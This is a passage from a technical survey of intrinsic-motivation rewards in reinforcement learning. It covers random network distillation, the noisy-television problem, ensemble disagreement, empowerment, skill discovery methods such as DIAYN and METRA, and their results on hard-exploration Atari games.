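An agent can also use prediction error to measure novelty, without predicting the future at all. In random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a target network f with fixed random weights turns each image x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to predict those numbers from the same image. The reward is its error:

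r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers have no meaning. The method works because a network usually predicts better on images like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image.

The predictor might learn to copy the target on every possible image, which would remove the reward even in new places. The distillation paper tested this with handwritten digits. Its predictor trained mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on unseen examples of that digit fell steadily as more examples of it were added to the training set, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy.

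"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) lists four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness in the target output, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. RND avoids the second because the target network always gives the same output for the same image, and the third because the predictor can be the same kind of network as the target.

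RND can still favour odd behaviour. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed rare in the agents' experience because they are hard to reach.

Researchers have since applied these novelty measures to language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) rewards a model for correct solutions to mathematics problems when they differ from its earlier correct solutions, as measured by the model's internal features. The average score on five sets of problems was 48.9 with RND, 48.1 with the elliptical bonus and 47.4 with nearest-neighbour distances. Four times as much ordinary training, without a novelty reward, gave 47.3, so the gain depended on the measure, and nearest-neighbour distances gave almost none.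 Adding the novelty bonus directly to the ordinary training reward made results worse.

### The noisy television

An agent that earns reward for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing random pictures. Suppose the reward is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. With a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome. The agent then earns nothing in a corridor it knows completely, but it earns about 10 bits each time a television switches to one of 1,000 equally likely pictures, however long it has been watching. Squared error has the same flaw. If the outcome of a fair coin toss is coded as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

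In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward only for reaching it. It never found the goal with the task reward alone, but usually learned to reach it every time once prediction error was added to the reward. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically with both random features and ICM features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

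An agent using ICM features had coped with white noise that it did not cause. Here, a change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training the inverse model to infer the agent's actions pushes the encoder to represent the picture. Learning controllable features therefore protects an agent only from randomness that it can't set off.

Randomness in the game itself can trap an agent in the same way as the television. In the distillation paper's version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in its forward model ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether its next step would take it across. RND handles this case better, since both rooms soon become familiar. It should do worse with a television that keeps showing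 new pictures, because each picture is an unfamiliar input, even though the target network's output for it is fixed.

Outcomes can also be unpredictable without being random. A robot that pushes a bunch of keys may never learn to predict where each key will land, even if the laws of motion fully determine it. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) use this example in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* to argue for a reward that depends on what the agent can still learn.

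### Rewarding disagreement

They train several forward models, usually five, with different starting weights and different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction of the k models. Suppose five models have seen few tosses of a coin and predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.068. After many tosses, all five predict about 0.5. The variance is then close to 0, although each model's squared error is still 0.25.

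To check this, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta built an environment from handwritten digits in which a 0 always led to another 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward remained higher after a 1, when the next digit was unpredictable, while the disagreement reward fell to almost zero after either digit. In the maze with the television, agents rewarded for disagreement also learned to reach the goal faster than agents rewarded for prediction error.

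Agents did significantly worse when they were rewarded for variance in the size of the models' errors instead of variance in the models' predictions. Two models can make equally large errors in opposite directions, and the agent then gets no reward even though the models still have a lot to learn.

Another advantage of disagreement is that the agent can compute it before acting, because the formula doesn't include the outcome. The agent can then calculate how a small change to its action would alter the reward, and adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. A real robot arm trained this way learned to interact with objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts. On new objects, about 67 per cent of its actions made contact, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for an arm trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on prediction error. The two trained arms differed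 in both reward and training method, so the gap does not show how much the reward contributed.

### Rewarding learning progress

An older remedy is to reward improvement in prediction. In its simplest form,

r = error before learning − error after learning

One kind of reward is the amount by which an agent reduces its prediction error. If practice reduces the error on a puzzle from 1 to 0.6, the agent earns 0.4. Once its error in predicting coin tosses has settled at 0.25, further tosses earn nothing on average. A task that is far too hard also earns nothing, because the agent makes no progress on it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed the idea for robots in 2007.

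Rewarding learning progress solves the noisy-television problem in principle, but it is hard to put into practice. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and the distillation paper describes such methods as computationally demanding and difficult to scale. The agent has to compare its model's predictions before and after an update, and with noisy data a single comparison may reflect chance more than learning.

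Information gain is a related quantity, and whether it solves the problem depends on what the information is about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the uncertainty of the next observation O into two parts:

H(O) = H(O | Z) + I(O; Z)

Here Z is the hidden state of the world, and both sides take the agent's history as given. The first term on the right is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The second is the information the observation gives about the state. Rewarding only the second term discourages an agent from watching static. But when the agent throws a fair die, the face that comes up is part of the state of the world, so seeing it always provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. An agent with this reward could keep throwing the die forever, which the paper calls "camping on a toy". Information about how the die works, such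 as whether it is fair, does run out. This kind of information gain, about the model's parameters, is the one closely related to learning progress.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

The rewards described so far fade as the agent gains experience. If the bonus for the left room of the grid runs out before the agent has opened the door, the agent has no more reason to return to the key than to go anywhere else. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore multiplies two kinds of novelty, one that resets every episode and one that lasts for the agent's lifetime.

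For the first, the agent stores the features of every state it has visited in the current episode. The features come from an inverse model, as in ICM. The reward for a state x is

r_episode = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + c), with K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

The sum covers the nearest stored neighbours, d is the distance to each, d_m² is a running average of typical squared distances, and c and ε are both 0.001. Each neighbour counts as K visits, where K is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 for a neighbour at the typical distance. Four exact matches give a reward of about 0.5, the same as a visit count of four would give, and ten neighbours at the typical distance give about 9.9.

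The second kind of novelty uses the RND error. A factor α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its running average, and the full reward is

r = r_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

If α is 2, a reward of 0.5 becomes 1. If the place is more familiar than average, α would fall below 1, but the formula sets a minimum of 1, so the reward stays at 0.5. The agent therefore still earns a reward the first time it visits a place in an episode, even if it visited that place in a thousand earlier episodes. In the grid, the agent would be rewarded for exploring both rooms in every episode.

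Badia and colleagues tested the reward in mazes of 21 by 21 cells whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Each episode used a new maze and ended if the agent walked into a wall. With the learned features, the agent explored each branch as far as it could before turning back. With random features, or with RND alone, the agent learned to avoid the walls but could earn reward by moving back and forth between two cells, since the changing colours made every image new. The test does not show what would happen if the agent could influence the colours. The inverse model compares only consecutive images, so it may miss effects of an action that appear later.

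### Conditional information gain

A recent method combines the same two timescales in a single formula. It applies to agents that learn a world model, which predicts what follows from their actions, and train their policies on short sequences imagined with it. A method called Plan2Explore rewards ensemble disagreement at each imagined step. An imagined sequence that passes the same uncertain junction ten times therefore earns ten full rewards, although most of the information might come from the first pass. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from the total information that a sequence would provide about the workings of the environment, w:

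I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, D)

D is the agent's past experience. Each term on the right measures what a step adds to both D and the earlier steps of the sequence. The exact value is too hard to compute for large neural networks, so they approximate it with an ensemble. For the second step of a sequence, their conditional information gain (CIG) reward is

r₂ = log(K₂₂ + v − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + v))

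K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the models' disagreements at the first and second steps, as in Plan2Explore. K₁₂ measures how far the models disagree in the same way at both steps, and v is an allowance for noise. Suppose K₁₁ and K₂₂ are both 1 and v is 0.1. The reward is log 1.1, or 0.10, if the disagreements are unrelated (K₁₂ = 0), but falls to −1.66 if they are identical (K₁₂ = 1). The reward for each later step is likewise reduced for disagreement shared with earlier steps.

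Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards on twelve tasks, without giving the agents any task reward. Three of the tasks were MiniGrid puzzles with random distractions that depended on the agent's actions. Agents trained with RND, ICM or APT almost never solved these puzzles. Only agents trained with CIG or Plan2Explore, which both use disagreement alone to detect uncertainty, continued to solve them, and those trained with CIG did so more often.

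The paper describes disagreement as immune to such noise "by construction", but in the paper's test of a simulated four-legged robot exploring a maze, added noise reduced Plan2Explore's coverage and had almost no effect on CIG's. Disagreement vanishes only once the models have reached the same average, and an agent may waste a good deal of time before then. In another noisy task, RND kept most of its coverage. Without noise, CIG was not always the best. APT solved one of the puzzles about twice as often, and Plan2Explore was faster on a task with few configurations to discover, where CIG had little repetition to discount.

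### Rewards that change as the agent learns

With the visit bonus, the nine cells behind the door of the grid are worth 9 on the agent's first tour, 6.4 on the second and 0.9 on the hundredth, ignoring discounting. By the time the agent has learned how valuable the right room is, its estimate is already out of date. With ICM, the reward shifts as the forward model improves and as the encoder, which is still learning, changes the features that the forward model has to predict.

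Badia and colleagues point out that a changing bonus can also turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one, because the reward depends on history that the current state doesn't include. They therefore give the agent its previous intrinsic reward as an input, along with a memory of the episode. Since their bonus never fades completely, they train one network to follow up to 32 policies with different bonus strengths. One policy uses no bonus, so the agent can stop exploring when it needs to perform the task.

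Both papers by Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, to keep its scale steady. In the distillation paper, the agent also estimates future task reward and future intrinsic reward separately, then adds the two. This lets the intrinsic return continue past "game over", so an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to get back to unexplored places. The task return stops at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

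The end of an episode can also reveal the task to an agent that is meant to train without one. In *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score, because the score depends mostly on surviving. The large-scale study therefore removed the end-of-episode signal from training. Its agents still learned to avoid dying, since death returned them to the familiar start of the game.

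When a reward falls to almost nothing, further training can damage what the agent has already learned. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues trained an ICM agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training there on the ICM reward alone, it covered only 97.5. They explain that the agent could not get past one difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it had almost no reward to guide its policy updates.

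How quickly the reward fades depends partly on training settings unrelated to the environment. Running more copies of a game at once gives the RND predictor more images to learn from at each update, so the reward would disappear sooner relative to the policy's progress. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes preventing this by training the predictor on a smaller share of the images as the number of copies grows.

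## How do rewards for control and distinct skills work?

Novelty and surprise usually fade as an agent gets to know its surroundings, but its control over them can last. A light switch, for example, still works after a thousand presses. Some researchers therefore reward an agent for being in situations where its actions make a difference, or for learning several behaviours that lead to recognisably different results.

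### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of control called empowerment. They pointed out that, other things being equal, players of the board game Othello do well to keep as many legal moves open as they can, and that people seek money and status partly to have more options.

To turn this into a number, they treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing n actions, and receives it through its sensors n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

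E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here I is mutual information, Sₙ is what the agent senses after the last action, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequence at random. If every action leads to the same result, empowerment is 0. If each sequence always leads to one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. An agent on an endless open grid that can stay put or move in four directions has 5 possible positions after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five, so its empowerment is 2.3, 3.7 and 5.9 bits respectively.

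In the grid with the key and door, suppose the agent stands in front of the door and stays in place when it walks into a wall. In three steps it can reach 9 different states without the key and 14 with it, so the key raises its empowerment from 3.17 to 3.81 bits, even though the formula has no term for keys. This gain depends on the planning horizon. When the agent has just picked up the key in the far corner, the doorway is four steps away, so three-step empowerment is the same whether or not the key fits the lock.

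Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. When Klyubin and colleagues put an immovable box on the open grid, five-step empowerment near it fell slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could then control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent could not sense the pushable box, the box made no difference. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice of sensors in the formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count.

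Empowerment handles the noisy television better than prediction error does. If a button switches to one of 1,000 pictures at random, the agent controls only whether the picture changes, so the television provides at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many pictures it has. But empowerment also rewards control that isn't useful. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv note in a companion paper on empowerment (2005) that an animal in a dark cave would gain empowerment from being able to make a flash that it can see, whether or not the flash helps it.

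The exact value of empowerment is also hard to compute. With five actions and ten steps there are nearly ten million action sequences, and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that researchers often have to use approximations. The original definition assumes that the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which later actions can respond to earlier results, which matters when the world is noisy.

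Empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (2013) stresses that the action choices that achieve the maximum are only used to calculate empowerment, and that an agent seeking empowerment doesn't necessarily act on them. Such an agent might carry a key to a spot near a door and stay there, where it has many options, without practising any of them.

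### Skills that a classifier can recognise

*Diversity is All You Need*, or DIAYN, by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), makes the agent practise its options. A single policy receives a code z as an extra input, and the behaviour it produces for each code is a skill. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code at random at the start of an episode, for example one of ten equally likely codes.
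2. Let the policy act on that code until the episode ends.
3. Train a classifier, q, to work out the code from the states that the agent visits.
4. Reward the agent at each step with r = log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true code in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it.

With ten codes, p(z) is 0.1. In a state that gives no clue to the code, q is also 0.1 and the reward is 0. If q is 0.5, the reward is log 5, or 1.61 using natural logarithms. A perfectly recognisable skill earns log 10, or about 2.30. Both the policy and the classifier do better when the skills are easier to tell apart, so improving one helps the other.

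On average, the reward is a lower bound on I(S;Z), the mutual information between states and codes, and the bound is exact when the classifier is as good as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret maximising this mutual information as maximising the empowerment of a higher-level agent whose actions are the skills.

DIAYN keeps the skills varied in two other ways. First, it keeps p(z), the distribution from which skills are drawn, fixed. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned this distribution and soon drew only a handful of skills, because the skills that were already distinctive came up more often and got more practice. Second, DIAYN adds a small reward for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly must stay in states far from those of the other skills to remain recognisable. In simple grid worlds, the best solution is for the skills to divide the states evenly,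 with each skill spending equal time in each of its own states.

With DIAYN, a simulated two-legged robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. When all the skills had to start in the same narrow hallway, the agent learned skills that left it and separated in the room beyond, because an agent will accept low reward for a while to earn more later.

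### A metre or a slight change of angle

Suppose ten skills make a robot stand with its elbow at ten slightly different angles, and ten others make it walk to spots a metre apart. If the classifier recognises every skill perfectly, both sets earn log 10 per step, so moving farther adds no reward. The walking skills may even earn less in total, because the classifier can't tell them apart until the robot has walked some distance.

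In the grid with the key, four skills could settle in the starting corner and the three cells around it. Each would earn log 4, or 1.39, per step, and the agent would earn nothing more by fetching the key. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to make skills distinguishable. The reward for randomness is meant to counter this, since random movements make small differences in angle harder to detect. But once the gaps between skills are larger than this random variation, there is little pressure to spread out further.

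In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) trace the problem to the use of mutual information, which depends only on probabilities and so would stay the same if every distance in the world were ten times larger. They replace mutual information with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work depends on both how much probability moves and how far.

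That requires a notion of distance. Differences between camera images are a poor one, since a change of lighting can alter every pixel. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps that it takes to get from one state to another. A neural network, φ, learns to place each state at a point in a small space, often with only two dimensions, subject to the rule that states one step apart must land at most 1 apart. States n steps apart can then land at most n apart. The code z is a direction in this space, and the reward is the distance moved in that direction:

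r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A step of 0.8 along z earns 0.8, a sideways step earns 0 and a step of 0.8 backwards earns −0.8. Ignoring discounting, the intermediate positions cancel over an episode and the total is (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, but METRA doesn't set φ back to 0 when an episode ends, so a skill earns more by ending further along z.

A skill that moves a robot's elbow between two positions three steps apart can earn at most 3, while one that ends 100 steps from where it began can earn up to 100. In the grid, the agent can get at most four steps from the start without the key, but the far corners of the right room are ten steps away. The agent can therefore earn more under METRA by fetching the key, provided it reaches the right room often enough for φ to represent it.

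The network φ trains on the same quantity as the policy, so its few dimensions come to represent the changes that take longest to make. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. For a walking robot, those directions tend to correspond to its position on the ground rather than the pose of its legs.

The METRA paper compared its method with 11 earlier ones. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving around from camera images with a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid. The floor was coloured so that the images revealed where the robot was. For walking robots, the paper mainly measured coverage by counting the different places on the ground that the robot visited, which suits a method that rewards travel. In a simulated kitchen, it counted completed tasks instead.

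METRA's distances are the same in both directions, even though some actions cannot be undone. If a robot can break a glass in one step, φ must place the intact glass and the broken glass at most 1 apart, although no number of steps leads back. Park and colleagues suggest using an asymmetric distance instead. They also note that their simplified reward covers only skills that move in a straight line through the learned space.

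### The dispute over METRA's success

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success after all. Mutual information skill learning (MISL) is the family of methods that includes DIAYN. Their argument covers both how METRA learns φ and how it trains the policy.

METRA's theory limits the length of every step in the learned space. The algorithm, however, adjusts a single penalty for all steps together, so it limits only their average squared length. In a long training run with the simulated ant, that average settled at 0.988, while individual steps varied and some broke the limit. This matters because an average limit closely resembles part of a standard lower bound on mutual information. Writing Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

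average of Δ · z − average of log E[exp(Δ · z′)]

where z is the code in use and z′ is a random one. If z′ is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, then Δ · z′ has a mean of 0 and a variance of |Δ|²/d, so for short steps the second term is about |Δ|²/(2d). Maximising the bound therefore means moving along z while keeping the average squared step small, which is nearly what METRA does. When Zheng and colleagues trained φ on the bound instead of METRA's objective, the ant explored just as well.

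METRA rewards the policy with the first term alone. A pure mutual information reward would also subtract the second term, which penalises long steps. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the agent failed to discover skills. They interpret METRA's reward as mutual information plus an exploration bonus. Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns φ from the mutual information bound but keeps METRA's reward for the policy. It performed about as well as METRA on most tasks. The other forms they tried in place of Δ · z did far worse.

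These experiments show that METRA doesn't need the Wasserstein distance to learn good features. They also support Park and colleagues' criticism of mutual information as a reward for behaviour. Unlike DIAYN, METRA and CSF both reward the policy for distance travelled in the learned space, using the same formula.

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why CSF's features might be useful. They prove that, under certain conditions, the features match the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation, even if the agent sees only images. One condition is that an ideal observer could identify the skill from any two consecutive states. A policy that acts as randomly as possible fails this condition because it ignores its skill code, so weighting DIAYN's reward for randomness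 too heavily could be harmful.

Other conditions are harder to meet. Every change of state must have the same length, and all directions of change must be equally common. The grid violates both, since the agent sometimes bumps into a wall and moves in only four directions. The paper supports the assumption about directions with measurements of CSF's learned features, which are weaker evidence than measurements of the true states would be. But it also reports that CSF recovered the true features in tests on simulated robots, from both images and direct readings of the state.

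### Counting how many skills are really different

If recognisable skills can be nearly identical, researchers need another way to say how varied a set is. In *VendiRL*, Lintunen adapts the Vendi score, which borrows from the way ecologists measure the diversity of species. The user chooses a function that rates the similarity of two skills, with 1 meaning identical, and puts the ratings for all n skills in a table, K. The score is

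exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. This gives an effective number of unique skills. Two skills with a similarity of 0 count as 2, and two identical skills count as 1. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the pair counts as 1.75 skills.

Lintunen scored eight skills by how much their paths overlapped. They counted as 2.6 distinct skills when they were random and 7.6 after training with mutual information. The score depends on the similarity function. The ten elbow positions would score close to 10 if similarity meant overlap between sets of joint angles, but close to 1 if it meant being near each other on the ground.

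VendiRL also uses the score as a reward, so a designer can choose what kind of variety to train for. In a two-dimensional world, one similarity function made the skills fan out at different angles, another made them push away from each other, and a third made some roam widely while others stayed in a small area. Each set was diverse by its own standard, so the designer has to choose among them based on some idea of what the skills are for.

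Some designers openly build such ideas into their methods. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes one recent method that uses language to make skills differ in meaning, and another that uses information about which changes of state are desirable. These methods may find more useful skills, but their rewards are not purely intrinsic.

### Choosing which skill to practise

DIAYN and METRA draw codes from a fixed distribution, so the agent spends as much time on skills it has mastered as on those it is still learning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, train a second policy to propose codes for the agent to practise. It favours codes with high "regret", which they estimate as

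regret(z) = V_now(z) − V_before(z)

where V is the intrinsic return that the agent expects from skill z, before and after the latest stage of training. Regret normally means the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible performance. This estimate is really a form of learning progress, applied to skills instead of predictions. A skill that has stopped improving gets little further practice, whether the agent has mastered it or is stuck.

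The method builds on METRA but treats the skill code z as a target point instead of a direction, which helps the agent distinguish places in the same direction behind different walls. It covered more ground than METRA in mazes but less on open ground. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drawing codes uniformly is already the best strategy on open ground, where every direction is equally promising. They also suggest that their method has more skills to learn because its targets vary in distance. Since they changed both how codes are chosen and what a code means, the gain in mazes can't be attributed to better selection alone.

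### Policies as points in a triangle

A varied set of skills may still leave out the one that a later task needs. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine worked out what skills learned by maximising mutual information can and can't offer in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which is the discounted time it spends in each state.

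Take a robot with three states: a hall, room B and room C. It starts in the hall, and once it enters a room it stays there. It can walk straight into either room. It can also linger by either door, in which case it has a 50 per cent chance at each step of slipping into that room. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four policies have these occupancies:

| Policy | Hall | Room B | Room C | Divergence from the average skill |
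|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Enter C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.347 |
| Linger by B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Linger by C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.288 |

Each policy's three shares add up to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for spending all the time in the hall, in B or in C. "Enter B" is halfway along the side from the hall to B, and "Linger by B" is a third of the way along it. The other two policies are at the matching points on the side from the hall to C. Joining the four points gives a four-sided figure inside the triangle.

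The robot can achieve every point in this figure and none outside it. It can reach a point between two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which one to follow. A single policy that makes a fresh random choice in each state can produce the same occupancy. With more states, the figure becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions.

Assigning a reward to each state corresponds to choosing a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. One of the corners is therefore always among the best policies, and every corner is best for some reward. For example, if the reward is 1 in the hall, 0 in room B and −1 in room C, the best policy is "Linger by B", with an average reward of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for "Enter B".

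### Which corners the skills reach

The mutual information between skills and states equals the average KL divergence of the skills' occupancies from their mean. To maximise it, an algorithm should use only the policies furthest from that mean. For the robot, this means choosing "Enter B" and "Enter C" with equal probability. Their mean occupancy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and each has a divergence of 0.347 from it. The lingering policies are closer, at 0.288, so giving them any probability would reduce the mutual information.

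The robot thus learns two skills, although the figure has four corners. Each is best for some reward, but neither is best if the task is to stay in the hall and avoid room C. Training with more codes would only produce copies of the same two skills.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that this happens in general. Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each is optimal for some reward. All of them are equally far from their average, which limits their number. The average has |S| − 1 adjustable numbers, where |S| is the number of states, and the shared distance adds one more. Each skill adds an equation, so there can be at most |S| different skills unless the corners line up in a special way. There can be up to |A| to the power |S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. For the key-and-door grid, with 27 states and four actions, the limits are 27 skills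 and about 18 quadrillion corners.

Two obvious repairs fail. The first uses the mutual information between skills and both states and actions, but in one example it still found only three of the six corners. The second trains a separate skill to repeat each combination of state and action. This can also miss optimal policies, because a task may reward being in either of two states, and the best policy for that task may not maximise how often any single combination occurs.

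### The best start against the worst reward

The same skills do better as a starting point for further learning. Suppose that the agent starts with occupancy d_start, learns the reward and then adapts to a new occupancy, d_new. The theorem gives this a cost:

cost = (best possible reward − reward under d_new) + D(d_new ‖ d_start)

The first part is the agent's regret in the usual sense, and the second is a penalty for moving away from d_start. The agent chooses d_new to minimise the total. An adversary who knows d_start chooses the reward to make that minimum as large as possible. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that the best d_start is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information, and that the worst-case total then equals that mutual information.

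The agent can always move to the best policy, which leaves no regret, only the divergence from its start. Regret plus divergence therefore never exceeds the divergence from the start to the furthest policy. The adversary can force the total up to this limit by setting the reward in each state to log(d_far/d_start), where d_far and d_start are the occupancies of the furthest policy and the start. The best start is therefore the point whose furthest policy is as close as possible, much as a town might place a fire station to shorten the drive to its most distant house. A classic result in information theory shows that maximising mutual information finds this point.

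The robot's best starting policy is to choose between the two rooms by tossing a fair coin, which limits the worst-case penalty to 0.347. Starting from an equal mixture of all four policies raises it to 0.361. Starting from "Enter B" makes it infinite, because a robot that never visits room C has an infinite divergence from one that does.

The weakest assumption is the adaptation step. The divergence penalises a change in behaviour without measuring how much practice the change takes. The robot needs to change only one decision to go from tossing a coin to always entering B, but an agent in a large maze might need thousands of attempts to find an equally small change in occupancy. The theorem also leaves out the search for the reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine show that their adaptation step is equivalent to an exact update directly on occupancies, which they describe as "somewhat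 unrealistic and idealized". Real agents adjust a neural network's weights and discover the effect on their occupancy by acting.

The theorem also assumes that the pretraining algorithm can give any probability to any policy and finds the true maximum. In practice, all the skills share one network, which may be unable to produce some occupancies. DIAYN also departs from the theory by fixing the probability of each code and by rewarding random actions, even though reaching a corner never requires randomness. METRA and CSF leave out part of the mutual information when they reward the policy, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, although they explored much further than DIAYN in these comparisons.

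The restriction to rewards that depend only on the state is less serious, because a designer can include the previous action in the state. But a larger state means more corners to miss. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that adaptation depends on how diverse and separable the skills are, and that maximising mutual information guarantees neither.

Finally, the theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the task. If nine tasks in ten rewarded the robot for being in room B, a starting behaviour that favoured B would need less adjustment on average, though more in the tenth task.

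## Do intrinsic bonuses help agents find rare task rewards?

An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn from a reward until it finds one. It usually searches by ε-greedy exploration, which means it takes the action it rates highest but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. Until it finds a reward, its ratings carry no information and it acts almost at random. In the grid with the key and door, ten random moves have about 1 chance in 117,000 of following one of the nine shortest routes to the goal. An agent allowed a few hundred random moves will still often reach the goal, because no move in that grid does lasting harm.

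In the Atari 2600 game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs through underground rooms to collect keys and treasure. The rooms are full of traps, so wandering usually ends in death, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from until it reaches one of these rewards.

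### Scores on one hard game

Marc Bellemare and colleagues made the game a standard test of exploration in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). Screens rarely repeat exactly, so they replaced visit counts with "pseudo-counts". A model estimates the probability ρ of seeing a given screen, and ρ′ is its estimate after one more sighting. The pseudo-count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

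If one more sighting of a screen raises its estimated probability from 1/10 to 2/11, N is 1, as if the agent had seen that screen once in ten. The bonus is 1/√N, as in the grid. The agent explored 15 rooms and scored 6,600 at best, while agents without special exploration methods could reliably reach about 2,500.

Random network distillation (RND), which rewards errors in predicting a fixed random network, went further. Burda and colleagues added it to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and compared average scores on six games with rare rewards:

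| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even with no task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms, because using keys to open doors led them to new places, which RND rewards. But these agents had no reason to repeat an action that scored points once it was familiar, so their scores fluctuated.

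RND agents seldom finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans of this length.

Methods that don't rely on a bonus later did far better on this game. Go-Explore, from *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to a place it has already reached and then explores from there. It beat the human record of 1.2 million points.

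### Beating the human benchmark on 57 games

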